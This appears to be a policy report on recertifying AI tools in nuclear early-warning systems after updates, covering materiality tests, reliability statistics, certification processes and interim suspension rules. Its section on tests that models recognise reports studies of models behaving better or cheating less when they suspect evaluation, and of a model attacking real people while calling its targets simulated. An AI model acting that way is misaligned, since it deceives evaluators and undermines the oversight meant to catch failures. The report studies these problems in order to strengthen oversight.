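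An update plan for a nuclear warning system should require a comparison of each version with the certified one and reserve some test images for the authority. It should expire after a year or a fixed number of updates, so that the authority reviews the whole series again. If an update made under the plan causes a serious error in service, the owner should stop using the plan until the authority knows why the tests missed it. These conditions make the plan stricter than an informal understanding that retraining is only maintenance.

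### Six changes to the watch-floor tool

The table applies each test to the same changes and assumes the authority has not approved any plan. The size test uses the EU's threshold of one third. Several answers are uncertain because the rules were written for other systems.

| Change | Differs from what was approved? | Unforeseen, and affects compliance or purpose? | Large enough? | Affects safety or use? |
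|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly retraining of the classifier with the same recipe | Depends on whether "algorithms" includes weights | Yes, if it affects accuracy | Yes | Yes, because it alters how the tool recognises missiles |
| Fine-tuning the language model on 50 examples to correct its date format | Probably not | Unknown until tested | No | Apparently not |
| A new version of the language model from the supplier | Probably | Probably | Only the supplier knows | Yes |
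| Lowering the "missile" threshold from 0.80 to 0.75 | No | Probably | No | Yes |
| Moving the tool from the North Atlantic to the Pacific | Yes | Yes, if the stated purpose names the region | No | Yes |
| Letting the language model send messages without approval | Yes, as a new mission | Yes | No | Yes |

The size test does worst. The only change it definitely counts as material is the quarterly retraining, which is the most routine of the six. It does not count the added ability to send messages, which is probably the most dangerous change.

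Comparing the tool with what was approved works well for the move to the Pacific and the new ability to send messages, because each changes what the tool is for or where it operates. But the comparison misses the lower threshold, which would give the officers about five times as many false "missile" labels even though the algorithm, mission and region stay the same.

The EU test gives the most conditional answers. This is partly a strength, because an owner benefits from planning ahead. If the owner had asked the authority to examine a threshold of 0.75 at the start, switching to it would need only a log entry. But the test cannot show whether the date-format change is material until someone has measured its effect, which is already part of the examination.

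The safety questions identify five of the six changes as material. The exception is the date-format change, which none of the tests reliably identifies because it is small, its purpose is harmless, and the tool's mission stays the same. The fine-tuning experiments still give good reason to test it.

The best rule for the watch-floor tool combines three of the tests and leaves out the size of the change. A change is material if it could affect a listed hazard, a critical function or the way people use the tool, or if nobody can show that it has no such effect. It is also material if the tool has moved outside the approved purpose and conditions, whether in one step or many. The only exemption is for changes that follow a plan the authority has accepted and pass every test in it.

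Under this rule, quarterly retraining of the classifier is immaterial if it follows an accepted plan, and the other five changes are material unless the authority has examined them in advance. The date-format change will often be harmless, so the rule will sometimes require a review that finds no problem, which will burden owners who fine-tune often. The opposite default would let a change into service because its developers could not think of a way for it to go wrong, which is roughly how Boeing treated the revision of MCAS.

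## How much of the old test evidence still counts

After deciding that a change is material, an authority still has to decide how much testing the new version needs. The old version may have thousands of test results and years of service. The authority has little left to examine if all of this evidence also applies to the new version, but has to start again if none of it does. It can therefore treat materiality as a question of which old results it may use for the new version.

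### The price of starting again

Suppose a system fails on a share p of its tasks. The chance that it completes n independent tasks without failing is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers want enough trials that a system this bad would pass them all only 5 per cent of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p). When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so

n ≈ −ln(0.05) / p ≈ 3 / p.

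Testers need about 3,000 trials without a failure to show with 95 per cent confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 tasks. They need about 30,000 to show that it fails less than once in 10,000. If the test plan allows one failure, they need about 4,700 trials to show the once-in-1,000 limit.

The five graders in the earlier example together read 360 of the watch-floor tool's drafts a day, so 3,000 drafts take them just over eight working days. If the language model changes four times a year and the authority discards the old evidence each time, the graders spend 33 working days a year reading drafts. Under the stricter limit they would have to read 120,000 drafts, which would take 333 working days, more than there are in a year.

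The image classifier takes much less work to retest than a language model, which writes a new draft each time that somebody has to read. The correct label for an archived image is still correct after retraining, so software can run the new version on 30,000 labelled images and count the errors without anyone looking at them. Only the old version's answers need replacing.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. If 3,000 drafts come from 30 nights, and a fault appears only on nights with heavy cloud, the graders have closer to 30 independent trials than 3,000. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) and *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) give more cautious calculations for such cases.

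### An argument that the new version is no worse

An authority could keep some of the old evidence if it had good reason to believe that the new version fails no more often than the old one. Engineers often make this argument informally. Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, worked out how strong it is, using examples such as replacing a nuclear reactor's emergency shutdown system.

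Their method is called conservative Bayesian inference. In ordinary Bayesian inference, an assessor gives a probability to every possible failure rate and then updates those probabilities with test results. Few people can honestly fill in the whole list. The conservative version asks for only a few beliefs, considers every set of probabilities that fits them, and reports the worst result. In the simplest useful case it needs four assumptions:

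- The old and new systems do the same job in the same conditions.
- The tests are independent and representative of real use.
- The assessor has a stated confidence in the old system, for example 99 per cent that its failure rate is at most 0.001.
- The assessor has a stated confidence that the new system's failure rate is no higher than the old one's, for example 90 per cent.

The assessor's doubts about the two beliefs, 1 and 10 per cent, might not overlap, so the probability that both are true could be as low as 89 per cent. In the worst case, the new system fails at a rate of exactly 0.001 if both beliefs are true and on every task if either is false. Before any tests of the new system, its expected failure rate in this worst case is therefore 0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 ≈ 0.111, or about one task in nine.

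Failure-free tests improve this quickly, because they rule out a system that fails every time. The worst remaining case is a system that fails often enough to matter but passed the tests by luck. The middle column below gives Littlewood and colleagues' results, and the last column applies their formula to an assessor who is only 50 per cent confident in the replacement.

| Failure-free tests of the new system | Worst-case expected failure rate, 90% confident | Worst-case expected failure rate, 50% confident |
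|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 | 0.510 |
| 10 | 0.0051 | 0.028 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 | 0.0013 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 | 0.00103 |

The old evidence helps most when there are few new tests. Ten failure-free trials alone would show, with 95 per cent confidence, only that the failure rate is below 26 per cent. Combined with strong confidence in the old system and its replacement, they bring the expected rate down to about one in 200. (An expected rate is an average over the possibilities and not a 95 per cent limit, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.)

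However, no number of tests brings the worst case below 0.001, because the assessor has said only that the old system is at least that good and the new one is at least as good as the old. Both statements are true if both systems fail at exactly that rate. A lower figure requires stronger beliefs about the old system. If the assessor also gives it a 50 per cent chance of being perfect, 10,000 failure-free tests reduce the worst case to 0.000037. That belief may be reasonable for a short shutdown program, but it is not reasonable for an image classifier.

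Littlewood and colleagues also warn that using the old system's probabilities as the starting point for the new one can be too optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. In one of their examples, this method gives an expected failure rate of about 0.000009 after 100,000 failure-free tests, while the true worst case is 0.000026, nearly three times as high.

The 90 per cent figure is the weak point. Littlewood and colleagues chose their numbers only as illustrations, and knew of no case where anyone had put a figure on such a belief. They suggest 50 per cent for a bug fix, reasoning that programmers improve a program more often than they damage it. Adding a safety check around an unchanged system justifies a higher figure. For example, if the watch-floor tool's engineers made its drafting program block any draft that contradicted the track list, there would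 be a strong case that the tool had become no worse. The case for a retrained classifier is weaker, because two training runs can produce equally accurate models that behave differently. When a supplier provides a new language model, the customer may have little evidence beyond the supplier's word.

The same mathematics applies when an unchanged system moves to new conditions that the owner believes are no more demanding than the old ones. Littlewood and colleagues mention the European rocket Ariane 5, whose builders held this belief wrongly when they reused the inertial platform, a navigation unit, from Ariane 4.

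In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculate the worst-case probability that software will keep working without failure. A commander may find this probability easier to use than an average failure rate.

### Comparing two versions item by item

The most direct way to find out whether a new version is no worse is to run both versions on the same items and compare each pair of answers. Suppose a classifier has 95 per cent accuracy on 10,000 test images both before and after retraining. The totals could hide this:

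| | New version right | New version wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 9,300 | 200 |
| Old version wrong | 200 | 300 |

Each version makes 500 errors, but 200 of the new version's errors are on images that the old one labelled correctly.

The kinds of images affected by the 200 new errors matter more than the number of errors. If the errors are spread across images of satellites and debris, officers might never notice. But if 40 of them are among the test set's 100 missile images, the new version is unfit for use, even if it classifies debris better than before. New errors can also do more harm than old ones of the same kind, because officers may have learned which mistakes to expect from the old version.

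Pairing also makes better use of the test items. In this example, the 95 per cent margin of error on the difference in accuracy is about 0.4 percentage points. If testers had tried each version on a separate set of 10,000 images, the margin would be 0.6 points, and they would need nearly 24,000 images in each set to match the paired result. The advantage is greatest for rare labels. Suppose that in the earlier example, where missed missiles rose from 2 to 8 out of 100, the new version missed the same two images as the old one and six more. If the versions were equally good at recognising missiles, each of those six changes would be equally likely to go either way, and all six would be for the worse only once in 64 times. Without pairing, the same totals would arise by chance about once in 20 times.

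Counting disagreements is also useful because it doesn't require anyone to know the right answer. If two versions agree on all of 30,000 representative inputs, the formula for failure-free trials gives 95 per cent confidence that they disagree on fewer than one in 10,000. The new version's failure rate can then be at most 0.0001 higher than the old one's, so nearly all the old evidence still counts. At 40 tracks an hour, the watch-floor tool could collect almost that many live tracks in a month. This method works well for a change that shouldn't affect the labels, such as a new graphics processor. It is of little use for a retrained classifier that disagrees with its predecessor on 4 per cent of images, because it would show only that the failure rate has risen by no more than about 4 percentage points.

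How much of the old evidence survives therefore depends on the change.

| Change | What the authority can keep |
|---|---|
| A rebuild that matches the certified version bit for bit | Everything |
| The same weights on new hardware, with no disagreement on 30,000 inputs | Nearly everything |
| A retrained classifier | The test images and their correct labels, but not the old scores |
| A new version of the language model | The test cases, and the grades of any drafts that are word for word the same |
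| A move to a new region | Results from conditions that both regions share |
| The discovery that some test images were also in the training set | Results on the other images |

Few drafts from a new language model will match the old ones exactly, so the fourth row saves little work.

### Small losses that add up

A test of whether a new version is no worse than the old one has to allow some margin, because no finite test can prove that two versions are exactly equal. Losses within that margin can add up when testers compare each version only with the last, as in the earlier example of a change plan. Ten updates that each lower accuracy by one percentage point take a classifier from 95 to 85 per cent, which triples its error rate.

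Statisticians who study drug trials call this bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (Feng, Emerson and Simon, 2019) simulated it for a company that keeps proposing updates to a diagnostic program. The simulation measured sensitivity, the share of sick patients the program identifies, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. To pass a comparison, an update had to show that it lost no more than 5 percentage points on either measure and improved at least one.

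In the first simulation, each proposal was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, with the measures switching each time. In the second, the proposals improved for 15 rounds, then declined for ten, improved for ten, and so on. The table gives averages over 50 runs, and the number of versions includes the original.

| Approval policy | Steady decline: versions approved | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Rise, then ups and downs: versions approved | Rise, then ups and downs: final sensitivity |
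|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 1 | 78.8% | 1 | 69.7% |
| Compare with the last approved version | 9.9 | 71.5% | 3.7 | 80.1% |
| Compare with the original | 2.2 | 77.9% | 43.4 | 74.9% |
| Compare with every approved version | 2.0 | 77.8% | 2.9 | 79.9% |

When each update was compared only with the last version, the program lost 7 points of sensitivity and nearly 7 points of specificity in about nine updates. Comparing with the original version prevented most of that loss but worked poorly in the second simulation. After the program had improved from 70 to about 80 per cent, an update could lose most of that gain and still beat the original. This policy led to as many as 6.3 bad approvals in 15 rounds, counting an approval as bad if the new version was unacceptable compared with any version approved earlier.

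Comparing each proposed update with every approved version worked in both simulations. This policy also limits the total risk of error. If a test has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly passing a bad update, a company that submits 15 bad updates has a 54 per cent chance of getting at least one through. Feng and colleagues therefore set a budget of 0.2 expected bad approvals for any 15 rounds, and each new proposal uses up part of it. The software compares a proposal with the oldest approved version first and stops at the first failure.

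In another simulation, where every proposal was 4 points better than the version in use, the strict policy took longer to accept the improvements. Average sensitivity over the period was 75.3 per cent under the strict policy, compared with 77.1 per cent under the policy based only on the last version.

These results assume that the patients stay much the same. In simulations where the better version kept changing, the strict policy had an average sensitivity of 68.7 per cent, against 71.2 per cent for never updating. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) seeks policies that can handle such changes, and notes that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data come from the same source throughout. An early-warning system is unlikely to meet that condition, because it faces different seasons and an adversary who adapts. Feng and colleagues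 also doubt that automatic approval can stay both fast and safe indefinitely. They suggest that human experts do a full analysis every couple of years, which fits the case for giving pre-approved change plans an expiry date.

The certifying authority should therefore compare every new version with the original certified one, whether or not a change plan applies. If later versions have been clearly better than the original, it should compare new ones with those as well, so that an update can't undo the improvement unnoticed.

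This rule requires owners to keep the original in working order, because the authority needs to run both versions on new items and cannot rely on old scores alone. Feng and colleagues tested proposals only on data collected afterwards, since a developer who has submitted ten versions against the same test set has had ten chances to adapt to it. A language model on a supplier's servers is harder to keep than a classifier the owner can store. Once the supplier withdraws the model, the authority has only its stored drafts for comparison.

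### Tests that the model recognises

Repeating a test is useful only if the model behaves in the test as it does in deployment. A classifier that labels one image at a time gives the same label to the same image in either setting, but a language model may pick up signs that it is being tested and behave differently.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2, and its *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that the model considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be under evaluation. This doesn't establish that the model behaved differently as a result. In its own audit, Anthropic found evidence in 43 per cent of transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped one of the model's choices, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. But *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation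 awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that the company published almost nothing about how those choices changed, so a reader can't tell whether the test results make the model look better or worse than it is.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, with correct and incorrect descriptions moving the results in opposite directions. A model that guesses the purpose wrongly may be solving a different problem from the one the testers set.

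Recertification is hardest when the old and new versions react differently to a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put two Claude models in an environment that tempts a model to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was part of a behaviour benchmark.

| Model | Cheating without the line | Cheating with the line |
|---|---|---|
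| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Without the line announcing the test, the newer version cheats 23 percentage points less often than the older one; with the line, the difference is 46 points, so the same update looks twice as good. The result comes from a single environment and a few days' work, and peralice calls it tentative. But it exposes the assumption in every paired comparison that the test measures the same thing in both versions. Specialists can disagree about this even with full access to the results. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI differ on whether newer models behaved better in one set of tests because of their training or because they suspected a test.

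An authority can still learn a good deal from tests that the model may have recognised as tests, if it treats failures and passes differently. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines an incident in which a model under test at AISI tried to attack real people outside the exercise. In reruns, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. The paper recommends counting bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model appears to believe that nothing is real. A pass deserves less weight if the model had reason to think it was being tested.

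The owner of the watch-floor tool can measure part of the problem. Engineers could run the same archived tracks through the language model twice, once with a line saying that this is an exercise, and have graders compare the drafts. They should do this for both the old and new versions. They should also remove obvious clues, such as dates from years ago or a set of tracks in which one in ten is a missile. The best evidence comes from running the new version beside the old one on live tracks, where the only difference from normal duty is that no officer reads the new drafts.

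Live tracks, however, contain almost no missiles. The authority can observe how the model describes airliners and debris without revealing a test, but it has to stage an attack to see how the model describes one. If the model has information about how rare attacks are, it may well identify the staged attack as a test.

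## Who decides, and what happens in the meantime

Somebody has to order these tests, and somebody has to decide whether the system stays in service until the results arrive. Four roles are involved, and they can fall to different people:

- noticing a change or a new piece of evidence
- reporting it
- judging whether it is material
- setting the system's status until the examination ends

An officer on the watch floor might notice that the language model's drafts have become shorter. The tool's programme manager, the official responsible for its development and upkeep, might report this to a safety office, whose engineers would judge whether the change matters. Meanwhile, the commander would decide whether officers keep using the drafts that night. If the programme manager held all four roles, one wrong judgement could end the process before anyone else knew the drafts had changed.

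### Knowledge, incentive and speed

| Candidate | Knows best | Possible bias | Can act within |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Exactly what changed | Has a deadline, and trusts the work | Minutes |
| Supplier of a foundation model | The model's training and servers | Has many other customers to please | Hours or days |
| Programme manager | The whole system, its contracts and its costs | Answers for schedule and budget | Days |
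| Commander | The mission, the operators and local conditions | Needs the tool tonight | Minutes |
| Independent safety body | Failures in many similar systems | Gets more blame for accidents than for delays | Weeks |
| Senior officials | The military need and the wider risk | Have public commitments, for example to speed | Months |

The developer is best placed to notice a change but is a poor judge of its effects, because an engineer who missed a side effect while writing an edit will probably miss it again when filling in a form about the edit. A supplier can act quickly once it accepts that something is wrong, as OpenAI did when it restored the earlier GPT-4o in about a day, but it doesn't know how a watch floor uses the drafts.

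An independent safety body has no schedule to meet, but it may lean towards withdrawing tools. Investigators may name it if it leaves a faulty tool in service, whereas if it withdraws a good tool and officers then react slowly to a real missile, few people will trace the delay to that decision. Leaning towards withdrawal is usually right for software that arms a weapon, but less obviously right for a warning aid.

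### How the Air Force reopens a nuclear certificate

The Department of the Air Force's *Nuclear Certification Program* (2020), last amended in March 2026, divides these roles among several offices. A modification to a certified system goes through five steps:

1. The programme manager assesses the modification. On seeing a possible effect on certification, the manager files a Nuclear Certification Impact Statement, which describes the change and gives the manager's own view of its effects on safety design, operating rules, technical manuals, crew training and the connection to the weapon.
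2. A certification team at the Air Force Nuclear Weapons Center sends the statement to the "process owners", the offices that each control part of the certificate. They include the Air Force Safety Center and the command that uses the system.
3. If none of these offices sees a need for action, the team sends the manager a no-impact letter. Otherwise, each office sets its requirements.
4. The manager turns the requirements into a detailed plan, which all the offices concerned must sign.
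5. The programme office carries out the plan. The Safety Center, as the independent agency for nuclear safety design, decides whether to certify that part, and for software it also chooses among the three levels of verification. The Nuclear Weapons Center issues the final letter once every part is complete.

The manager must file at least 45 days before asking companies to bid for the work or reaching an equivalent milestone. Early filing makes objections easier to address. For a model, the equivalent would be filing a report before the training run starts, while engineers can still change the data.

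The manager has a say, but other offices can overrule the manager, and each may notice something the others miss. For example, if the owner of the watch-floor tool wanted to raise its limit from 40 tracks an hour to 60, the safety engineers might find nothing wrong with the software, but the command might object that the officers could no longer open every image they have to check.

The process is weakest at the start, because it begins only if the manager sees a possible impact. For example, fine-tuning the language model to correct its date format doesn't change the connection to other equipment, the operating rules, the manuals or the training. The manager could in good faith file nothing, and nobody at the Safety Center would learn that the weights had changed.

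The Air Force has other ways to catch an unreported change. Units compare all their certified support equipment with a master list every year, and the process owners read inspection and deficiency reports. A group of specialists also reviews each nuclear weapon system periodically. These checks work well for a crane with the wrong identification plate, but a fine-tuned model looks the same from outside as the original and may go months without a deficiency report. The master list normally changes once a month, while the flattering version of GPT-4o was released and withdrawn in less than a week.

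The remedy is to send automatic notices of changes straight to the certification team, so that the manager no longer makes the first judgement. The manager could mark a notice "no impact expected" but could not withhold it.

### Who judges that a weapon "substantially differs"

Directive 3000.09 gives the final decision on autonomous weapons to much more senior officials. Before formal development, the Department of Defense requires approval from the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Before fielding, it requires approval from the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment instead of the under secretary for research and engineering, along with the other two officials.

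These officials review only the weapons that others submit. The military departments, the Special Operations Command and the defence agencies must submit any weapon "for which approval is required", so the organisation that modifies an approved weapon is also the first to judge whether the new version "substantially differs" from the approved one. It may ask for advice from the Autonomous Weapon System Working Group, whose members include lawyers, testers and AI specialists. The group advises only on request, and the directive gives it no power to call in a weapon that nobody has submitted.

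The department requires a written determination when a weapon belongs to an exempt class, such as certain supervised defences against incoming attacks. The directive does not require one for a judgement that a modified weapon is still close enough to the old one, so that judgement may not be recorded outside the programme.

Under both sets of rules, someone close to the programme decides whether to start the process. A nuclear programme manager who has doubts can send a routine form to a standing team. A military service that has doubts about an autonomous weapon faces two reviews by some of the busiest people in the Pentagon, so it has more reason than the nuclear programme manager to conclude that a change is small.

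Outsiders can't check how often this happens because the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). The body that makes the first judgment on drones may also be changing. *Hegseth creates powerful new drone office, pulling authority from the military services* (Scanlon, 2026) describes the reorganisation as a step towards fielding weapons faster.

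In cases of urgent military need, any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review. A waiver does not remove the separate duty to test changes, but the directive does not limit how long a waiver lasts. Since December 2025 the department has had to notify the defence committees of Congress within 30 days of a waiver, stating the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*. They propose a further notice whenever a waiver outlasts its expected duration. The White House memorandum of June 2026 is stricter about a different kind of exception, allowing an agency to keep working for at most a year at a time with a company that repeatedly violates the memorandum's policies.

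The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the next defence act would write the senior review into law and create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The repository would help people notice problems in systems like their own. However, the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) also reports that the Pentagon's budget request would cut the operational testing office by two-thirds. That office decides what further tests a changed weapon needs.

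### Boeing's judgement of its own change

The 737 MAX is probably the best-documented case of a manufacturer judging whether its own change was material. Boeing designed MCAS, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, for a rare situation, a tight, high-speed turn close to a stall. The early version moved the tail only if sensors detected both a steep angle to the airflow and strong g-forces.

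The 2016 revision extended the system to low speeds, where g-forces are weaker, so Boeing dropped the g-force condition. One faulty angle sensor could then trigger the new, larger tail movement, and trigger it again seconds after the pilots corrected it.

Boeing kept its rating of an unintended activation at "major", two steps below "catastrophic" on the aviation scale. In setting that rating, Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise and correct the problem within seconds. The US National Transportation Safety Board found in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests of the hazard had left out the other cockpit alarms that a failed sensor would set off.

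The Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the revision, but the people who had to judge it, including key certification engineers and the staff who approved pilot training, did not. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, concluded in October 2019 that separate FAA groups had received information about MCAS in fragments, and that nobody had evaluated MCAS as one complete function.

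Boeing staff also withheld information. According to a 2020 report by the House transportation committee's majority staff, senior managers approved the redesign, and within hours a Boeing pilot asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS, though a jury later acquitted one of them of fraud.

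Delegation made this easier. US law lets the FAA authorise a manufacturer's employees to approve designs on its behalf. According to the inspector general, the FAA at first delegated 28 of the aircraft's 87 certification plans to Boeing, and by November 2016 it had delegated 79 of 91. About 1,500 Boeing employees acted for the FAA, overseen by an FAA office with fewer than 50 staff. In an internal survey that year, 39 per cent of respondents reported perceiving potential undue pressure.

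Delegating makes sense because the FAA could never hire enough engineers to check every part of an airliner, and Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft best. But a regulator that delegates based on an early description needs to be told when that description is no longer accurate.

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires airliner makers to disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can alter the flight path without a pilot's command. Makers must also report later changes that would materially alter what they submitted. The FAA must approve each maker's employee who acts on its behalf, and it may not delegate findings on critical design features until it has checked the maker's assumptions about human behaviour.

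The duty to report material changes still relies on the maker's judgement. Under another provision, the FAA must set milestones during certification at which it checks for itself whether a system has changed enough to count as new or unusual. A certifying authority for models could likewise compare the running configuration with the certified one every quarter, even when it has received no report.

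This case shows that a capable company with a strong interest in safety can misjudge its own changes, and that a regulator can have some of the relevant information without acting on it. One case cannot show how often makers misjudge their changes, because correct judgements rarely lead to an investigation.

### The argument for local decisions

Commanders and programme managers can object that a distant safety office would be slow and badly informed. Watch staff who find a security hole at night cannot wait for a committee to decide, and the engineer on duty may understand the tool better than anyone at that office.

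Their strongest point is about workload. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026, puts the Department of Defense's AI uses at 378 as of February. At that time, the department's office for overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*). If that office had to judge every change, and each use produced 20 trigger events a year, as the watch-floor tool does, three people would face 7,560 reports a year, or about 11 each per working day. Even ten people would face more than three each per day. Reviewers with that workload would soon approve nearly everything, and their signatures would protect the programme managers more than the officers.

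The need for speed is a much stronger reason to let local officers stop using a model than to let them accept a new one. An officer who sees the language model invent tracks should be able to switch it off immediately, but a new version rarely has to enter service the same night. The main exception is the security hole, for which the commander could install the patch, report it the same day and accept an examination afterwards.

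To limit the authority's workload, the programme office can handle changes that need only a log entry or a regression test, and the authority can audit a random sample of the office's decisions. If 5 per cent of the office's "no impact" decisions were wrong, an audit of 60 of them would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error.

Local staff should therefore be free to make the conditions of use stricter, but not looser. The Personnel Reliability Program follows a similar principle: a certifying official acting alone can suspend someone, but reinstatement after decertification needs approval from a much higher level. For the watch-floor tool, anyone could report a problem, the officer on duty could restrict or stop the tool, and an independent office would decide whether the problem was material and when normal use could resume. Senior officials would decide only whether to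 accept a known risk to meet an urgent need.

### The assessment team that Congress ordered

A department-wide body might eventually supply some of this independent judgement. The U.S. Congress's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025), part of the annual defence act, requires the Department of Defense to set up a team, led by its chief digital and AI officer, to write a standard framework for assessing the department's models. The framework must include test procedures, documentation rules and levels of assessment that depend on the risk of each use.

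| Deadline | What the department must complete |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Name lead organisations for AI applications |
| 1 June 2027 | Finish the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assess all major AI systems |

Only the first date has passed, and there appears to be no public record of whether the department met it. The department must brief the defence committees within 30 days of completing each item. Basumallik and colleagues point out that suppliers will release many new models before the first assessments are due.

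The law does not require a new assessment when a model changes. It requires the framework to include "time periods for validating" models, which could become expiry dates. The team can also add trigger events. If it doesn't, the department could assess a system in December 2027 and replace its language model in January 2028 without reopening the assessment.

The watch-floor tool might escape the mandatory assessment because a "major" system must, among other conditions, have at least 500 users in the department each year, and five crews of six officers would make only 30. Basumallik and colleagues criticise this threshold because some of the most powerful systems, with the most serious uses, may have only a few users. The number of users is a poor measure of risk in nuclear command and control, where one officer's report can matter more than the work of 10,000 clerks.

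The team's leader also has mixed incentives, because the same person heads the office that must be able to deploy new models within 30 days of release. Congress also gave the team the purpose of enabling "rapid development or procurement". According to GAO, the office has trouble with staffing and with collaboration across the department. Since August 2025, its head has reported to the under secretary for research and engineering rather than directly to the deputy secretary. The team could write good common test methods, but it would be a weak substitute for a body like the Air Force Safety Center.

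The White House ordered defence and intelligence officials to draft standard test methods by early October 2026, including methods for sustaining high-security AI systems. If the methods cover changes after approval, they could be more relevant to recertification than the framework.

### Five statuses

When a change is planned, the certified version stays in service until the new one passes. Deciding what to do in the meantime is harder when the trigger is unexpected, such as an unannounced change by the supplier, an unreported edit or a newly discovered flaw. The person in charge then has five options.

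| Status | On the watch floor | Suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continue | Officers use the tool as before | A doubt that quick tests have largely settled | Nobody returns to the question |
| Restrict | The tool keeps running with fewer powers, fewer regions or extra checks | A doubt about one known part of its work | Officers skip the extra checks |
| Return to the previous version | Engineers restore the certified configuration | An unapproved change | The old version has faults too, or no longer fits the sensors |
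| Suspend | Officers work without the tool | A fault of unknown extent | Officers miss something the tool would have found |
| Decertify | The tool leaves service until it earns a new certificate | Evidence that the original approval was unsound | Replacing it takes months |

The Department of the Air Force distinguishes restriction from decertification. It may bar a single certified item from use with nuclear weapons at any time and for any reason, without decertifying it. The master list identifies restricted items individually, for example by serial number. That works for a damaged trailer, but every copy of a model shares the same fault, so restrictions on a model have to apply to a version, a region or a use.

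To return to the previous version, engineers have to restore the whole configuration, not just the old weights and prompts. The old classifier running with a new sensor's firmware, for example, is a combination that nobody has tested.

The 737 MAX shows the danger of a weak restriction. Nine days after the first crash, which happened in October 2018, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual on how to respond to the fault involved. An FAA analysis that December estimated that the fleet would suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the fault. The agency accepted the risk for the months that Boeing needed to change the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. The restriction relied on pilots to recognise and correct the fault quickly, even though the first crash had called into question whether they could.

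If officers missed an error in the language model's drafts, telling them to read more carefully would be a restriction of the same kind. It would be safer to switch off the drafts and have the officers work from the classifier's labels and the track list.

### The default for a warning aid

Suspending a missile-warning aid prevents harm from its errors, but it also creates a danger, because missiles the aid might have detected could go unnoticed. By contrast, grounding an airliner costs money and delays passengers but removes the danger of that aircraft crashing.

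A rough calculation shows when suspension makes sense. Suppose officers with a sound tool miss 1 per cent of missiles, officers alone miss 4 per cent, and officers who rely on a faulty tool miss 20 per cent. If p is the probability that the tool is faulty, keeping it in service leads to fewer misses than suspending it as long as

20p + 1(1 − p) < 4,

which means p < 3/19, or about 16 per cent. These figures are invented, and the authority should do a separate calculation for false reports of an attack, which could be the worse error. But the example shows why a rule of "suspend on any doubt" can increase the number of missed missiles. At a 5 per cent chance of a fault, keeping the tool would mean missing about 2 per cent of missiles rather than 4.

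An adversary could also exploit an automatic suspension. If the tool shut down whenever traffic passed 40 tracks an hour, the adversary could fly enough extra aircraft to switch it off just before an attack.

A warning aid should therefore return by default to its last certified version when someone has changed the system and that version still fits its sensors and conditions. When no such version exists, as with a newly found flaw, use of the aid should be restricted by default. If the flaw is that the aid misses missiles, officers could open the image behind every track instead of only those labelled "missile". At 40 tracks an hour, one officer doing this work would have 90 seconds for each image. A crew might keep that up for a few shifts but not for three months.

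A trigger event should, by default, immediately suspend any power the language model has to act. For example, if the model can send messages to a higher headquarters, it should lose that power, because an officer can send the messages instead. The authority should suspend the whole tool if the fault could produce a convincing false report of an attack, or if nobody can tell which outputs the fault affects.

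Every interim status needs an end date and a named person who must decide by then. For an office tool, missing the date could lead to automatic suspension. For a warning aid, the decision should pass to a more senior official, so that a missed deadline does not shut the tool down during a crisis.

Suspension is a real option only if the officers can still do the work themselves. The certificate should require each crew to stand some training watches without the tool, with simulated missiles among the tracks. Those watches would preserve the skill and provide a measured figure to replace the invented 4 per cent.
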